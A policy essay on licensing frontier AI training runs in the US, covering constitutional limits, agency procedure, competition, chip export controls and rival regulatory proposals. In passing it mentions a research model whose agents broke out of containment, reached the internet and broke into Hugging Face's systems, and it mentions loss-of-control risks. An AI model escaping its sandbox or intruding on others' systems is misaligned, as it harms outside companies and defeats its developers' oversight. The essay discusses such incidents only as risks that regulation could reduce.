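| Training licence | The safeguards can handle the predicted abilities, and the run will stop if they cannot | Developer | Risk below a set limit, with doubt counting against the developer | Yes, for the benefits used to justify the run | For fees, deadlines and compensation, but never containment |

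A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule lists "undue hardship" among the special circumstances that can justify an exemption, but the applicant must still show that the exemption would create no undue risk to the public. A training licence could use almost the same wording, which would help a developer facing an unusually expensive requirement without letting it train a model it could not contain.

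## Limits set by US constitutional and administrative law

No existing American statute clearly lets a regulator require permission before a training run, so a training licence would need a new act of Congress. Developers could then challenge the act under the First Amendment. If courts agreed that training or releasing a model is speech, the government might have to justify every refusal, which would shift the burden of persuasion away from developers.

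### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts allow the harshest kind, a flat ban on publication, only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm, a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

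A licensing requirement is a milder restraint than a ban, because officials may grant the licence. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it. The state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law gave exhibitors too little protection. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) draw four requirements from this and related cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal.

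Suppose a run's chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01, as in the earlier example. The developer would not get a licence if it had the burden of proof, but if the government had the burden, it would have to permit a run that costs society about $40 billion on average.

The deadlines in CAIP's 2024 bill also conflict with those the Supreme Court set in a 1971 case about imported pictures. The Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court and the lower court 60 days to decide. The bill would give its agency 60 days before any appeal began, and a developer would have to keep waiting if the agency was late. That wait would amount to refusal by default, which is hard to defend if the licence covers speech.

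The rule on burdens has exceptions. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the city required licences for sexually oriented businesses, including bookshops. The lead opinion required a prompt decision and prompt court review, but did not make the city carry the burden of proof in court, because officials were not judging particular books or films and a business with a lot to lose would pursue its own appeal. Both reasons could apply to a frontier developer. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that permits for large events in parks did not need the *Freedman* safeguards at all, because they did not depend on what anyone planned to say. *Freedman* is therefore the greatest threat to a licence that depends on what a model might say.

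### The cases on software code

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled for him in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas. It expressed no opinion on object code, the version that machines run. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the rehearing. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that the ruling has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

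Other appeals courts disagreed about how much protection code should get. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that code can be speech between programmers, but that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected. It upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because the law targeted what the program did.

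The most important recent ruling is the Third Circuit's February 2026 decision in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. New Jersey had made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing guns to anyone in the state who lacked a manufacturer's licence. Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims its protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. She noted that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even though doing so is a good way to teach someone how. Defense Distributed lost because it said too little in its complaint about how its files were expressive, so the court did not consider the question of prior restraint.

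Under this approach, an AI developer would have to show that training is expressive before the government had to justify anything. But the ruling binds federal courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most leading developers are based in California. The ruling also may not last. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) lists a petition of 10 August, in which Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts are now split over when the First Amendment covers code.

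### Whether training is speech

A training run starts with algorithms that people have written. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects these, since engineers discuss and teach them. But a training licence would restrict only running the algorithms on a very large scale, and developers would still be free to publish them.

The training run itself looks much more like conduct, because chips adjust weights and nobody receives a message. Under *Corley*, instructing a computer is not speech. Rozenshtein makes a similar argument about the finished weights, which are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read. He answers the objection that weights are a compressed form of the training data, and so resemble scientific data, by arguing that people mainly use them to make a machine do something. He allows for rare exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest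 AI regulation.

The opposing argument is that the Constitution also protects the means of producing speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. By the same logic, a state could not justify licensing printing presses on the ground that they are machines. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data, set alignment objectives and shape guardrails. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Court treated social media companies' selection of posts as expressive. Since developers make most of these choices before or during training, his argument applies directly to a training licence.

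Barthold also argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reply that models do not intend to communicate anything, so their output is not speech and users have no right to receive it as speech. Mark and Scher think users' intentions are enough, because a person can mean to say something through a model even if the model distorts it. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI output has no protected speaker, but that courts should still apply some scrutiny to rules on AI, as they do to rules on loudspeakers and other tools that help people speak.

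Courts have barely begun to address whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that it is. She did let the company raise its users' right to receive speech.

The argument that a licence regulates conduct is strong when the licence is mainly about containment. An agent that breaks into another company's computers does the same damage whether or not anyone reads its output. The argument that a licence restricts speech is stronger at release, when millions of people may use the model to write and learn, and officials may start deciding what it can output.

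### What would survive under each view

| How a court sees the licence | What the government must show | What would probably survive |
|---|---|---|
| A rule on conduct, with no speech involved | A rational basis | The whole scheme, including the developer's burden of persuasion |
| A rule on computing that incidentally affects speech | An important interest and a reasonable fit | Compute thresholds, containment, security and hold points, probably with the burden still on the developer |
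| A licence that depends on what the model may say | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule, plus the *Freedman* safeguards | A licence with short deadlines and quick court review, and with the burden on the government |
| A flat ban on speech | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Very few refusals; security rules and liability for break-ins could remain |

A real scheme would probably mix the second and third kinds. A limit on computation would apply regardless of content, while a test of whether a model gives instructions for making a bioweapon would depend on it. Mark and Scher think national security could justify such tests. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to teach peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They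 expect courts to find the danger of help with bioweapons more convincing than the danger of loss of control, which is more speculative.

The alternatives analysis is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the containment rules. An official can demand a stronger sandbox without considering the content of the model's output. But deciding that the public does not need another general-purpose model, because a narrower one would do, comes close to judging which speech is valuable. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the comparison to safeguards, timing and computation, though that would exclude alternatives like the narrow chemistry model, which was the best option in the antibiotics example.

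Even if courts moved the burden to the government, Congress could still choose what the government had to prove. It could adapt an idea from Anthropic's June framework and require the government to show only that a developer failed a specified containment test or never ran it. A court might reject this if no developer could pass the test, because the licensing requirement would then amount to a ban.

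### The charge against CAIP's bill

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called CAIP's 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the remark and replied that such critics raise false alarms about almost every bill. He wanted experts who could distinguish bills that courts would certainly strike down from those that are only doubtful. His complaint about the critics may be fair, but it does not address whether the bill is constitutional.

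Duffield has a reasonable case against parts of the bill. The bill requires permits to possess and deploy weights as well as to train a model, and it lets officials consider an applicant's reputation. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave a mayor almost unlimited discretion over permits for newspaper racks, because officials can use such discretion to punish critics. A developer that wants to publish an open model also has a better speech claim than one told to fix its sandbox.

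However, the bill provides for prompt decisions, appeals and court review. Its criteria for a training permit concern computation, forecasts and plans to prevent escape, not opinions. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software based on what it does. Mark and Scher cite several examples, including a prosecution for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors. Duffield's charge is therefore too sweeping when applied to the training permit, though a court might well strike down the reputation criterion or a refusal to let a developer publish weights.

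The bill also asks courts to amend any unconstitutional part so that it reduces security risks as far as the Constitution permits. Mowshowitz likes this idea, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that it will not rewrite laws to save them. Congress would be safer writing the fallback itself, for example as a second procedure that puts the burden of proof on the government and takes effect if courts reject the first.

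### What Congress and the agency must explain

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act did not let the EPA push electricity generation from coal towards other sources. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is a major question. CAIP's bill addresses this by declaring that Congress intends the bill's agency to use every method in the act to reduce major security risks. That would help, but it would be safer for the bill to state plainly that nobody may train above the threshold without a licence and that the developer must prove its case.

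Courts also used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without saying whether to count the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, a judge would make the final decision. That choice determined whether the developer in the earlier example needed a licence. Congress can instead expressly give the agency power to define what counts toward the threshold. It must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but the Supreme Court has applied that requirement leniently, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

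The agency must give good reasons for its decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, partly because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. A decision is "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or relies on factors that Congress did not intend. An AI regulator would have to explain why it set the licensing threshold at 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^25, and why it believed one developer's forecast but not another's.

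An agency can meet this duty while placing the burden of proof on developers. If the statute requires the developer to prove safety, a serious gap in the evidence is a good reason to refuse a license, as it was for Oklo's reactor. Courts are also especially reluctant to overrule an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science, a principle from a 1983 case on nuclear waste.

CAIP's bill would limit court review much further. A judge could set aside a rule that tightened a definition or scoring criterion only if the agency had exceeded its authority, or if there was clear and convincing evidence that setting the rule aside would not pose major security risks. Mowshowitz had mixed feelings about this clause, but he objected strongly to another, which would let the agency take a rule that Congress had disapproved, change one important threshold or consequence by 20%, and issue it again.

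Rulemaking is also slow. Mark and Scher describe up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting drafting. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be almost three times larger by then. Mark and Scher also list steps for approving new information requests, which add up to another 268 days, although they give the total as 208.

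Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from these procedures. The agency could also put technical details in individual licences, which do not need public comment. But the more it decides case by case, the more its power resembles the open-ended discretion that courts reject when speech is involved.

### When a developer gains a protected interest

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A licence can count as property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university declined to renew a professor's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because a property interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", and he had only hoped to be rehired.

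An applicant's position therefore depends on how Congress writes the law. A developer can only hope for a licence if the agency *may* grant one, but has a much stronger claim if it meets conditions under which the agency *must* grant one. Mark and Scher doubt that courts would recognise an interest before the model exists, but they warn that developers may sue over money spent on preparation. *Roth* suggests that spending alone would not be enough.

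A developer that already has a licence is better protected than an applicant. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. In an emergency, the hearing can come after the suspension. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court allowed New York to suspend a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test, provided that a prompt hearing followed. An AI regulator could probably suspend a dangerous run in the same way.

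Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, whoever asks for an order in a formal hearing carries the burden of persuasion unless another statute provides otherwise. The developer therefore carries the burden when it applies for a licence, but the agency carries it when it tries to revoke one. Hold points can put the burden back on the developer. For example, if a licence covers only the first 10^26 FLOP, the developer must apply again to continue.

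But the Act also provides that if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the licence stays in force until the agency decides. A developer could argue that this rule lets it keep training past a hold point while the agency considers its request. Congress would need to exclude training licences from the rule.

### Whether existing statutes are enough

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys powers that the government already has, from defence production law to rules on biological weapons, and concludes that they could support parts of a licensing regime but not a complete one.

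The Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from industry. President Biden's 2023 order relied on it to require reports on large training runs, and nobody challenged that use in court before President Trump revoked the order. The Act also lets the President prioritize certain contracts and allocate scarce materials and services. Mark and Scher think a generous reading of these powers might let officials tell cloud providers to refuse customers the government has not vetted. But they argue that the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict their use. Bullock and colleagues consider a similar objection to the reporting requirement weak. The two views are compatible, since requiring a report is a much smaller step than forbidding a run. The Act's powers are also temporary, and the 2019 renewal lasted only until September 2025.

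Export control law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public comment. It sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of these laws. Giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology can also count as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the department's authority over models plausible and thinks it fits model weights best, since they are the technology itself.

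It is less clear whether the law covers people who use a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that these users never see the weights or source code. The department might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the export rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

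None of this creates a training licence. If American employees train a model in an American data centre, they export nothing. The department could stop foreign employees from handling the weights, which would badly disrupt many laboratories, but they could continue with other staff. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most economic sanctions, is similarly limited because it requires a foreign interest. The Act also bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's output.

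An executive order cannot supply the missing authority to require licences, because a president can use only powers that the Constitution or a statute provides. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 disclaimed any such authority.

Federal contracts are the closest substitute available to a president. The government could refuse to buy AI services from any company that did not submit its large training runs for approval, and the company would bear the burden of satisfying the government. Bullock and colleagues think the government is reasonably likely to use funding conditions for some kind of AI oversight. But a developer could avoid these conditions by giving up federal business, and one that had never sold to the government would lose nothing.

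## Competition, training abroad and rival approaches

A licensing law that survived in court could still keep new companies out of the market or move dangerous training runs to countries that don't require a licence. Critics raise both problems, and some propose rules that wouldn't require permission before training.

### How a licence could protect established companies

For a large run, waiting for a decision would cost a newcomer far more than preparing the application. Suppose a start-up has rented 50,000 chips at $2 an hour for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A 60-day review would cost it $144 million in rent, about three-quarters of the cost of the run itself. An established company could use the idle chips to serve its customers. If that recovered 80% of the rent, the same review would cost it $29 million.

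Established companies also have better evidence. CAIP's criteria would reward their reputation and forecasting record directly. Under any criteria, they could test the planned safeguards on their existing models. A newcomer may have no model of its own and could test its sandbox with another company's, but would then depend on a competitor for access.

The regulator would depend for expertise on the companies it licenses. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that this can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen without corruption, because officials who work closely with a company's engineers, and know less than they do, find it hard not to defer to them.

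*Certified Safe* uses aircraft certification as its main model. Under that system, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety review of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. A House committee blamed Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for weak oversight.

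OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, carries a similar risk. It would have CAISI work with developers and others on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, replies that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs industry's help, but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

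Ball also worries that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press a single AI regulator to hold back a technology that threatens their income. A licence limited to containment and security would give them few grounds for this. An alternatives analysis would give them more, since a company that sells specialised software could use the public comments to obstruct a general-purpose competitor.

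It is less clear that leading developers want this kind of protection, though a rule can protect them even if they never asked for it. Ball notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers to entry in recent decades, and Altman later turned against his own licensing proposal.

### Evidence from other industries

The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that stricter American drug regulation had sharply reduced the research productivity of small drug companies. Large companies lost much less productivity and gained sales as their smaller competitors weakened.

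Stephen Ryan's 2012 study of American cement plants found a similar effect after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The changes made it much more expensive to open a new plant, and Ryan put the resulting loss to cement buyers and producers at between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Existing producers gained because they faced less competition, though an estimate based only on compliance costs would have shown them losing money.

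Ariel Stern's 2017 study of high-risk medical devices suggests published guidelines as a partial remedy. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than later applicants, and small companies were less likely to go first. The extra wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, but it shrank when the FDA published objective guidelines. An AI regulator could likewise publish what it expects of a sandbox or a forecast. Leading developers would usually be the first to apply for each larger size of run, so uncertainty would hurt them most, and later applicants could learn from the published decisions.

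None of these industries closely resembles frontier AI, but they show that compliance costs alone are a poor guide to how much a permit system affects competition.

### Whether newcomers could afford the runs anyway

Supporters of licensing reply that very few companies can pay for the runs it would cover. Belfield calculates that the largest run of 2030 could take 2×10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power. That could require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, more than any start-up, university or open-source group could raise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

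The reply is convincing for runs on that scale, but less convincing when applied to every run above a fixed threshold. A well-funded start-up can already afford the $190 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs. In a market with five leading companies, one more competitor could make a real difference to prices and choice.

The effect on competition depends heavily on how the regulator moves the threshold. If it raises the threshold as the largest runs grow, a licence will remain a minor expense for a few rich companies. But if it lowers the threshold because models with a dangerous ability are getting cheaper to train, smaller companies will need licences too, and a long review could put them out of business.

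### Moving a refused run abroad

Congress could apply a licensing law to American companies wherever they train, so a developer that was refused a license could not escape the law just by renting chips in another country. The developer would have to move its headquarters and staff, or give its plans to a foreign company. Either way, someone would still need the chips, and the hypothetical run of 3×10^26 FLOP used 100,000 of them for 117 days.

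Belfield proposes controlling access to those chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make advanced AI chips, or the equipment for producing them, would export them only to countries with adequate rules for frontier AI. A new International AI Agency would set the standards and check whether each country met them. The plan is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material depend on international safeguards. A country that tried to attract developers with weak rules, which Belfield calls a "compute haven", would lose access to new chips.

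The agreement would need only a few members at first. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many steps in the supply chain have one to three companies. By comparison, 6 to 59 companies make each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries jointly control. The agreement would disrupt little ordinary trade, since advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

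Belfield argues that countries could not get around the agreement by stockpiling chips, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. That is true of a country that wants to stay at the frontier for years, but one that already had 100,000 modern chips could host the hypothetical run after it was refused elsewhere and finish it in four months, before the loss of future imports mattered much. The later stages of Belfield's proposal include chips that can verify their location or accept remote commands, which could stop such a run, but older chips would lack these features.

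Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency agreed its model for inspections thirteen years after its founding. Large importers without frontier AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, might resent the agreement. Ball adds that controls on valuable goods encourage smuggling and tend to expand. American chip controls began with a narrow set of products in 2022, and within about two years the government had drafted rules for large data centres around the world.

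### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Those controls provide the best evidence that computing can move to avoid a national rule. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as the United States restricted sales to China, and that Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared free to rent them in those four countries.

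The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule in November to close this route. The rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

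The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds assumed earlier, that many chips would take 17 months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP and 14 years to complete one of 10^26. The rule therefore applies at far fewer chips than a customer would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

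The rule also applies after the sale. If a foreign data centre later starts serving a restricted company above the limit, it needs permission, even for chips it has already installed. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the practice outright.

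None of this would stop an American developer from moving a refused run abroad, because the rule applies according to where the customer is headquartered, not what it is training. The rule requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying companies with American headquarters. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also removed a never-enforced Biden-era control on exporting the weights of very advanced models. This could make it easier for a developer to take a partly trained model abroad, although the Commerce Department can still restrict a particular company by letter, as it did with Anthropic.

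Congress could adapt the same method to a training licence. Exporters would have to check that a foreign data centre will host runs above the compute threshold only if an approved regulator has licensed them, and the data centre would need permission to change its plans. Congress should authorise this explicitly. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and that BIS supported a bill to extend its authority.

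### The argument about China

Opponents of a national licence fear that China would take the lead while American developers waited for permission. Ball, objecting to lawsuits, writes that every month matters in this competition. A slow licensing agency would raise the same concern.

If a licence added two months to every generation of American models and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the American lead, which ChinaTalk estimated at six to seven months, would disappear after roughly three generations. But Chinese developers gain much of their speed by following American ones, so they would probably slow down too. A review done while the developer was still preparing its data and chips would add much less than two months.

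Chip controls could make up for some of the lost time. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule would help protect the American lead. Ball thinks the earlier controls worked reasonably well, though they did not prevent China's DeepSeek from building strong models. He also expects China to develop its own advanced chips eventually, and the controls have given it more reason to invest in them. Once it does, chip exports would give the United States little influence over training in China, and Belfield's agreement would lose much of its force.

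A licence could even help preserve the lead if it required developers to protect their weights and research secrets, since a lead gives little advantage if a competitor can quickly steal the results. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own models.

The effect of foreign competition also depends on which danger the licence is meant to prevent. If criminals could soon get the same hacking tool from a Chinese company, refusing the American run would prevent little misuse. Loss of control is different because each run adds its own risk. If two runs each have a 1% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 2%, and refusing one roughly halves it even if the other goes ahead. The exception is an American model that would help defend against the Chinese one. A developer that claims this benefit should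 have to support the claim in its application, as it would for any other benefit.

An agreement that included China would deal with the problem more directly. Belfield thinks this is unlikely in the near term because of general hostility, Chinese anger about chip controls and American fears of espionage. Ball sees no current path to a global system. Under Belfield's plan, though, China could regain access to advanced chips by accepting inspections, which the current controls do not allow. China's growing interest in AI safety rules makes such an offer worth testing.

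For now, the concern about China supports keeping reviews short and the threshold high, but it only weakly supports letting a developer start a run in a sandbox that no outsider has checked.

### What rival approaches require before training

Several proposals try to avoid these problems by not requiring permission for individual runs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan depart furthest from licensing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect highly capable models to remain widely available and want society to put much more effort into withstanding harm from them.

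| Approach | Duties before training | Risks it handles better than a licence | What it leaves until after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private certification | None, unless the company opts in | Customers' misuse of released models | Break-ins by uncertified companies' models |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based rules | Company-wide duties, from disclosure to close supervision | Theft of research secrets; several small models working together | Disasters caused by companies that spend too little to qualify |
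| OpenAI's blueprint | Security for unreleased weights, and periodic outside assessments | Dangerous abilities that appear only in the finished model | Many escapes during training; releases that go ahead despite a warning |
| Resilience | None | Misuse of foreign, stolen or openly available models | Any attack that gets past the defences |

### Private certification

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join and which body to use. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

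Competition between the private bodies should keep costs down and encourage better testing methods, but it could also lead developers to pick the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission withdraw a careless body's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. That penalty may be too drastic to use. If three of the five leading developers shared one certifier, withdrawing its licence over one company's failure would expose all three to lawsuits.

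This approach suits misuse, which depends on how thousands of customers use a model and changes too quickly for a single decision before training to address. It is weaker on containment, because a developer that disliked a certifier's strict sandbox rules could decline certification and lose only its legal protection. Ball would keep developers liable when a model they are using internally escapes and harms outsiders. Victims of a break-in could then sue, but a company could not pay for the worst losses.

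### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, or plans to, so officials would not have to decide which operations count towards a training run, or when an updated model becomes a new one. The rules could cover everything the developer does, including experiments, staff vetting and models it never releases. The rules would have applied to the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, whatever its size.

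They compare this with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not become riskier after it leaves the factory. The banking comparison suits agents that developers run every day and keep modifying.

The spending limit would still miss some large runs. If final runs took 12% of research computing, as at Z.ai, a company that spent $190 million on a run of 10^26 FLOP would spend about $1.6 billion on research computing and would qualify. If final runs took 23%, as at MiniMax, the company would spend about $830 million and might not qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers.

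The proposal to regulate companies based on their spending leaves open what the rules should require, from regular disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive. Disclosure alone would not stop a run with poor containment, but the proposal would work well alongside a training licence. The spending test could decide which companies a regulator supervises, and the largest runs at those companies could also need permission.

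### OpenAI's blueprint

Under the blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, developers would have to secure unreleased weights, assess severe risks and hire outside auditors every year. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

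Khan points out that this makes the evaluation weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the release go ahead automatically. She also thinks lawsuits are a poor fallback for the worst cases, because liability cannot undo a catastrophe. But OpenAI's proposal has one advantage over a training licence, since CAISI would test a finished model instead of relying on a forecast.

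The blueprint offers less protection during training. Outside assessors would periodically examine a company's internal monitoring and its internal use of highly capable models, and these reviews might have exposed OpenAI's own problems in May and June. But the duty to report incidents covers deployed models, so a developer might not have to report that a research model had reached the internet.

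Khan also questions whether the blueprint would protect small companies, as OpenAI intends. She describes its audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Dropping the need for permission would not remove that barrier. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers, and a House draft implied roughly $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. That would be ten times what Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and enough to review many training runs as well.

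### Resilience

RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and recommends making it the central goal of AI policy. This could mean fixing software flaws faster, watching for new diseases and protecting power grids. Kapoor and his co-authors call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their position builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

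AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against licensing. The methods for building AI are well known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would delay access to new capabilities by only a few months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control open models, online access and eventually research. The essay also argues that restrictions are harder to justify if they are imposed before any harm has occurred, burden people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking.

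This is a strong argument against relying on licences to prevent misuse. Better defences work against any attacker, whether their model came from California, from China or from a run too small to need a licence. They also don't require anyone to predict what a model will be able to do.

It is less persuasive about accidents during training. A developer whose agents break into another company is directly responsible for the harm, so a rule about its sandbox does not punish it for someone else's crime. The rule also would not bypass normal lawmaking if Congress passed it. Stronger defences at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out, but it seems unfair to make every company prepare for attacks by models that developers should have contained. Society also could not recover from a loss of control that ended in extinction.

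A few months can also be valuable. The same essay accepts that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A training licence could give them more, because officials would learn from the application which abilities the developer expects, months before the model exists. If the developer forecast a large jump in hacking skill, for example, officials could use the time during training to warn the companies that maintain widely used software.
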